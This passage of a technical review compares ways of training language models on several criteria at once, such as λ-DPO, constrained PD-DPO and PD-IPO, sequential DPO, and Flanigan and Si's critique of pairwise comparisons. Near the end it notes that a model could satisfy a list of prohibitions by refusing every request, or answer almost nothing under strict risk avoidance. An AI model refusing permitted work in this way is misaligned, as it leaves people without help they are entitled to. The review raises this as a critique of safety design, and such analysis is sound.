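Sun and colleagues say that users can change the weights λ after training to get a different balance from the same model. Their equations do not support this, because the policy never receives λ as an input. The loss is also linear in λ, so training with random weights has the same average effect as training with the average weights, and the model learns one fixed compromise.

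On four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, λ-DPO's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 1.0 to 4.8 points higher than DPO's. Tests with different weights on the smallest Llama model suggest that mixing criteria explains only a small part of this:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO | 43.7% |
| λ-DPO, helpfulness only | 45.6% |
| λ-DPO, honesty only | 45.6% |
| λ-DPO, instruction following only | 45.8% |
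| λ-DPO, fluency only | 45.5% |
| λ-DPO, equal weights | 46.2% |
| λ-DPO, learned weights | 46.8% |

A single criterion produces about three quarters of the gain from equal weights, so that much of it probably comes from learning from more than two answers at a time. The learned weights depend on predicted benchmark performance, which gives them an advantage on those benchmarks. The benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so they do not measure whether a model trained with more weight on honesty is more honest when honesty conflicts with helpfulness.

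Unlike λ-DPO, Controllable Preference Optimization gives the policy a desired level for each chosen criterion in the prompt, such as 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty. A user can therefore ask for a different balance without retraining. The method still combines the criteria in a weighted reward, so a gain on one criterion can make up for missing the requested level on another.

### Constraints on harmful answers

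A constraint comes closer to a priority. Let the cost c(x, y) measure how harmful an answer is, with 0 as the limit. Ideally, the policy would maximise reward without ever giving an answer with a cost above 0. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* describes this as hard to achieve with neural networks. Like many earlier studies, it requires only the average cost to stay at or below 0. A policy can then meet the constraint while giving one dangerous answer with a cost of 9 for every nine harmless answers with a cost of −1.

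The standard way to enforce the limit is to maximise r − λc, where λ now acts as a price on harm. The paper's PD-DPO method (PD stands for primal-dual) works in three steps:

1. Train a policy with ordinary DPO on pairs that show which answer is more helpful.
2. Train a second policy on pairs that show which answer is more harmful.
3. Estimate the second policy's average cost, raise λ if it is above 0 or lower λ if it is below, and repeat the second step.

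For each pair in the second step, let g_r be the first policy's implicit reward gap in favour of the more harmful answer, and g the second policy's. The same algebra as for MODPO gives the loss

−log σ( (g_r − g) / λ )

Suppose one answer scores 3 points higher than another on helpfulness but also 2 points higher on harm. At λ = 1, the target for g is 3 − 2 = 1, so the policy favours the more harmful answer. Raising λ to 2 changes the target to 3 − 4 = −1, so the policy favours the safer one.

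Since pairs cannot show which answers are above the limit, PD-DPO also uses labels that mark individual answers as safe or unsafe. The version that adjusts λ used 1,024 of these labels.

A second method, PD-IPO, does without Bradley-Terry scores. Let a(y) be the chance that people judge an answer more harmful than a random answer from the reference model, and let h_r and h be the two policies' log-ratio differences between answers y and y′. The loss is the average of

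( h_r − h − (λ/β) · (a(y) − a(y′)) )²

and the average of a(y) over the policy's answers has to stay below a chosen limit. For the reference model, this average is always 50%, because it is competing against itself. A limit of 45% therefore requires the policy to be somewhat safer than the reference model. If the reference model is dangerous, the policy can meet the limit and still be dangerous.

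The researchers trained both methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgments of helpfulness and harm. Two automated models scored the answers, and higher scores are better in every column. SafeDPO is an earlier method that modifies the preference data for safety before applying DPO.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: safety | Llama 3 8B: helpfulness | Qwen2.5 7B: safety | Qwen2.5 7B: helpfulness |
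|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.9 | −5.3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| DPO on harm judgments only | 5.7 | −3.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| SafeDPO | 13.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 1 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 3 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| PD-IPO, λ = 0.75 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 3.2 |

Raising λ made the PD-DPO models safer but less helpful. PD-IPO was the safest on both models, but it had more information, because the researchers repeatedly compared each sampled answer with others. These scores are averages, so they don't show how many answers were dangerous, which matters most for a strict priority.

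Developers can also encode a priority in the labels without changing DPO's loss. For each pair, they choose the accurate answer if only one is accurate, and otherwise choose the one with better style. The accurate answer is then preferred whenever accuracy and style conflict, so training keeps raising its probability relative to the other answer's. Whether the model applies the same rule to new prompts depends on how many different conflicts the training data contains.

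### Training on one criterion after another

Another approach is to run DPO on one criterion and then on the next. In theory, this produces another weighted sum. The best policy after the first stage is proportional to π_ref · exp(r₁/β₁). If the second stage uses that policy as its reference model, the result is

π₂ proportional to π_ref · exp(r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂)

The order of the stages makes no difference to this formula. A lower β gives a criterion more weight, but neither criterion takes priority.

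In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two criteria from each of four datasets, in both orders. They updated about 1% as many parameters as the full model has. The table shows the share of test pairs on which training had moved the model towards the preferred answer, compared with the original model. A score of 50% means no overall change.

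| Dataset | Order of training | First criterion after stage 1 | First criterion after stage 2 | Second criterion after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogue data) | harmless, helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF | helpful, harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity, coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 59.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence, verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 83.9% |
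| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless, helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpful, harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback | instruction following, honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback | honesty, instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% | 87.9% |

The second stage partly overwrote the first in five of the eight runs. On UltraFeedback, the second stage improved scores on both criteria, because mostly the same answers score well on both. Training on instruction following alone had already raised the honesty score to 84.3%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness signal was so strong that later training on helpfulness did not weaken it.

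The order of the criteria did not establish a priority. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness had a higher final score than helpfulness whether it came first or last, and it scored slightly higher when it came first. On the other datasets, too, final scores depended much more on the criterion than on its position, as the formula suggests.

Averages can hide how much a later training stage overwrites. When a model was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF for helpfulness first and then harmlessness, its average implicit reward gap on helpfulness pairs doubled during the harmlessness stage, from 0.62 to 1.23. But the share of pairs on which the model had moved in the right direction fell by 10 percentage points. The gap must have grown a lot on some pairs while shrinking on many others.

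Bhandari and colleagues also compared the directions in which training on each criterion moved the model's parameters. The directions were almost perpendicular in every run, which they take as tentative evidence that the second stage doesn't directly oppose the first. This evidence is weak because, among 84 million trainable parameters, even unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. The study also used only one model and one random seed. On HH-RLHF, fewer than 1% of prompts appeared under both criteria, so that test measured how well the model retained each criterion, not which one it would follow if they conflicted on the same prompt.

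### Priorities that concern a whole pattern of answers

All these methods assume that people can apply a criterion to one answer at a time. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) argues that some priorities concern how a system behaves across many decisions.

Suppose a system hands out two equally useful goods, one at a time, to Ann or Ben, and someone wants both to get something. This person would want the first good to go to Ann if the second goes to Ben, but not if the second also goes to Ann. Asked only about the first good, they have no reason to choose either recipient. In Flanigan and Si's model, people answer by considering every way the system might make its other decisions. They prove that if the reasons on each side balance exactly, as here, the priority has no effect on pairwise choices. A learner then cannot infer how important the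 priority is from any number of pairs, even if it knows the priority may exist.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose the person gives equality 99% of the weight and family 1%, and Ann is a relative. Equality does not affect the comparisons, so the person chooses Ann every time, and a learner that assumes a single score infers that Ann should get both goods. By the person's own weights, that outcome is worth 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one good each is worth 0.995. A priority that does affect individual choices can cause a similar error. If someone wants Ann to get slightly more than half of the goods, each comparison slightly favours Ann, and the learner again gives her everything.

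Flanigan and Si mostly discuss decisions such as allocating kidneys, but say that their results apply wherever developers learn values from pairwise comparisons, including in language models. For example, an assistant should give the same advice to two patients who differ only in ethnicity, and nobody can check this by looking at one answer.

Their analysis covers only systems that always make the same decision in the same situation. A language model can choose at random, so it could treat both people equally on average by favouring Ann half the time. But equal treatment requires two particular answers to match, and random choice would not help with that. Annotators could compare whole sets of answers, or see the system's other decisions before choosing. Comparing sets seems the better remedy, because a deployed model usually can't see what it has told other users.

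### When one person's priorities conflict

Even when people can judge a single answer, they may have strong reasons on both sides. Flanigan and Si call this internal pluralism: one person has several priorities, each with its own authority, and may be unable to settle a conflict between them. Their model adds up the weighted reasons for each answer separately, as s₁ and s₂:

- The person is indifferent if s₁ + s₂ is below a threshold τ_r.
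- The person is conflicted if s₁ + s₂ is at least τ_r but |s₁ − s₂| is less than τ_κ · (s₁ + s₂).
- Otherwise, the person prefers the answer with the stronger reasons.

If both thresholds are 0.25, a person whose reasons for two answers add up to 0.45 and 0.40 is conflicted, while a person whose reasons add up to 0.05 and 0 is indifferent. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, which is 0.05 in both cases, so it assigns both people the same slight preference.

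Some evidence suggests that such indecision is common. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts of interviews in which 20 people each made three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, and eight did so on at least two choices. The signs included hedging and self-correction, so some of these people may have been thinking aloud.

Flanigan and Si then simulated people who had to choose even when they were undecided. The learner estimated how much weight each person gave to five features of the candidates. Some simulated people flipped a coin when undecided, some followed their most important priority, and some chose the candidate most like themselves. The errors in the learned weights were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The resulting decisions lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the achievable value on average, but the worst single decision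 lost 17% to 39%. Forced choices may therefore do little harm in everyday use but a lot in rare cases.

Letting people report indecision also made learning faster. The table shows the error in the weights after 100 questions, with both thresholds at 0.4. The largest possible error is 2.

| How the learner handles indecision | Error |
|---|---|
| People report it, and the learner uses the reports | 0.014 |
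| People always choose, exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes | 0.16 |
| The learner discards undecided answers | 0.34 |

An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the reasons are nearly balanced or that neither side has much weight. Asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent added almost nothing, so a single "can't decide" option would be enough for learning the weights. A developer might still want to know which choices people find painful.

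The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, but real annotators might overuse the "undecided" option to save effort. The learner also selected the most informative questions, whereas the comparisons in an ordinary preference dataset are not selected this way. DPO would need a loss that can handle undecided answers, such as those used in versions of DPO that allow ties.

### Recording reasons

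If annotators say why they chose an answer, developers can sort the preference pairs by criterion. A pair with the reason "it misreads the ferritin level" would go into the accuracy data and one with "it is condescending" into the style data, and MODPO or PD-DPO could then use the two sets separately. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping reasons because a system that learns only what people prefer on average doesn't learn how to resolve conflicts between truthfulness, safety and privacy.

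Flanigan and Si propose a more thorough version called priority-aware learning. People first describe in their own words how the system should behave, then compare answers and explain their choices. Whenever an explanation reveals a new priority, the learner reinterprets all the earlier choices with that priority included. Knowing the priorities also means the learner only has to find their weights.

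The best objection to asking people for their reasons is that they don't always know why they chose an answer, and may give a reason that sounds good but played no part. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that translating a verbal priority into a formula can also go wrong. "Save as many people as possible" could mean saving the larger group as often as possible, or treating a single exception as a failure. They suggest that the learner stay uncertain about the translation and ask again when it matters. Asking for reasons also doesn't remove the need for other kinds of questions. If pairwise choices don't reveal a priority, a person can state it, but the choices still won't show how much weight it should have.

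### Relying on prohibitions

Cheng argues that developers should mainly teach models what people reject. On this view, errors such as false statements or unsafe instructions are separate, verifiable, and wrong in every context. Each new prohibition rules out more answers, until almost anything left is acceptable. Cheng cites an experiment in which a model trained only by penalizing wrong mathematical solutions did as well as models trained with PPO and GRPO. The explanation is that pretraining has already made good answers likely, so removing bad ones shifts probability to the good ones.

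Mathematics is a favourable case because a program can check the answer. Elsewhere, the probability taken from a bad answer may go to a worse one. For example, when Razin and colleagues trained a model to make "Never" less likely, "Yes" became more likely. Prohibitions can also conflict, as when a rule against revealing private information clashes with a rule against withholding a warning that could save a life. A model could obey all of Cheng's example rules, which forbid things like writing malware and inventing citations, by refusing every request.

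Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone need positive preferences, and proposes prohibitions only for safety, facts and logic. This amounts to a threshold priority, in which answers must first be acceptable and are then chosen by preference. It fits the blood-test example, where only the right style depends on the reader.

Zhou and colleagues also want some requirements to override preferences, so that, for example, a helpful answer does not excuse a privacy violation. But they disagree that a fixed list is enough, because the constraints that apply depend on the context and are often uncertain. They want the system to identify the constraints first, then choose from a wider range of actions, including asking a question, admitting uncertainty, refusing or referring the matter to a person.

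Uncertainty is a problem for any absolute constraint. Almost every medical answer has some chance of causing harm, so a model that gave strict priority to avoiding all risk could hardly answer anything. Developers have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is itself a trade-off between safety and usefulness. A constraint can still help by making them set the limit openly, before a user's request makes breaking it look worthwhile.

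### Values that are not preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues make the more radical criticism that even a complete record of someone's preferences would not capture the rich meaning of their values, and that some values may not be comparable on a common scale. They propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects should agree on. A medical assistant would then follow the standards of good medical advice, even where patients would rate flattery more highly.

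The best reply is that somebody still has to choose and interpret these standards, and will need people's judgments to do so. Comparisons can supply some of those judgments if developers ask annotators "Which answer better meets the standards of good medical advice?" instead of "Which answer do you prefer?" DPO can learn from these labels with the same loss, although it will again reduce a judgment with several parts to a single score.

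Higher-order preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, raise a similar difficulty. A patient may prefer a reassuring answer but wish they preferred a frank one. An ordinary comparison records only the preference for reassurance. A developer could ask which answer the patient would want on reflection, and train on that instead. But the two questions may produce opposite labels for the same pair, and then someone has to decide which label should count. A patient who has just received bad news may have good reason to want reassurance first, even though a considered wish may seem to have more authority than a momentary one.
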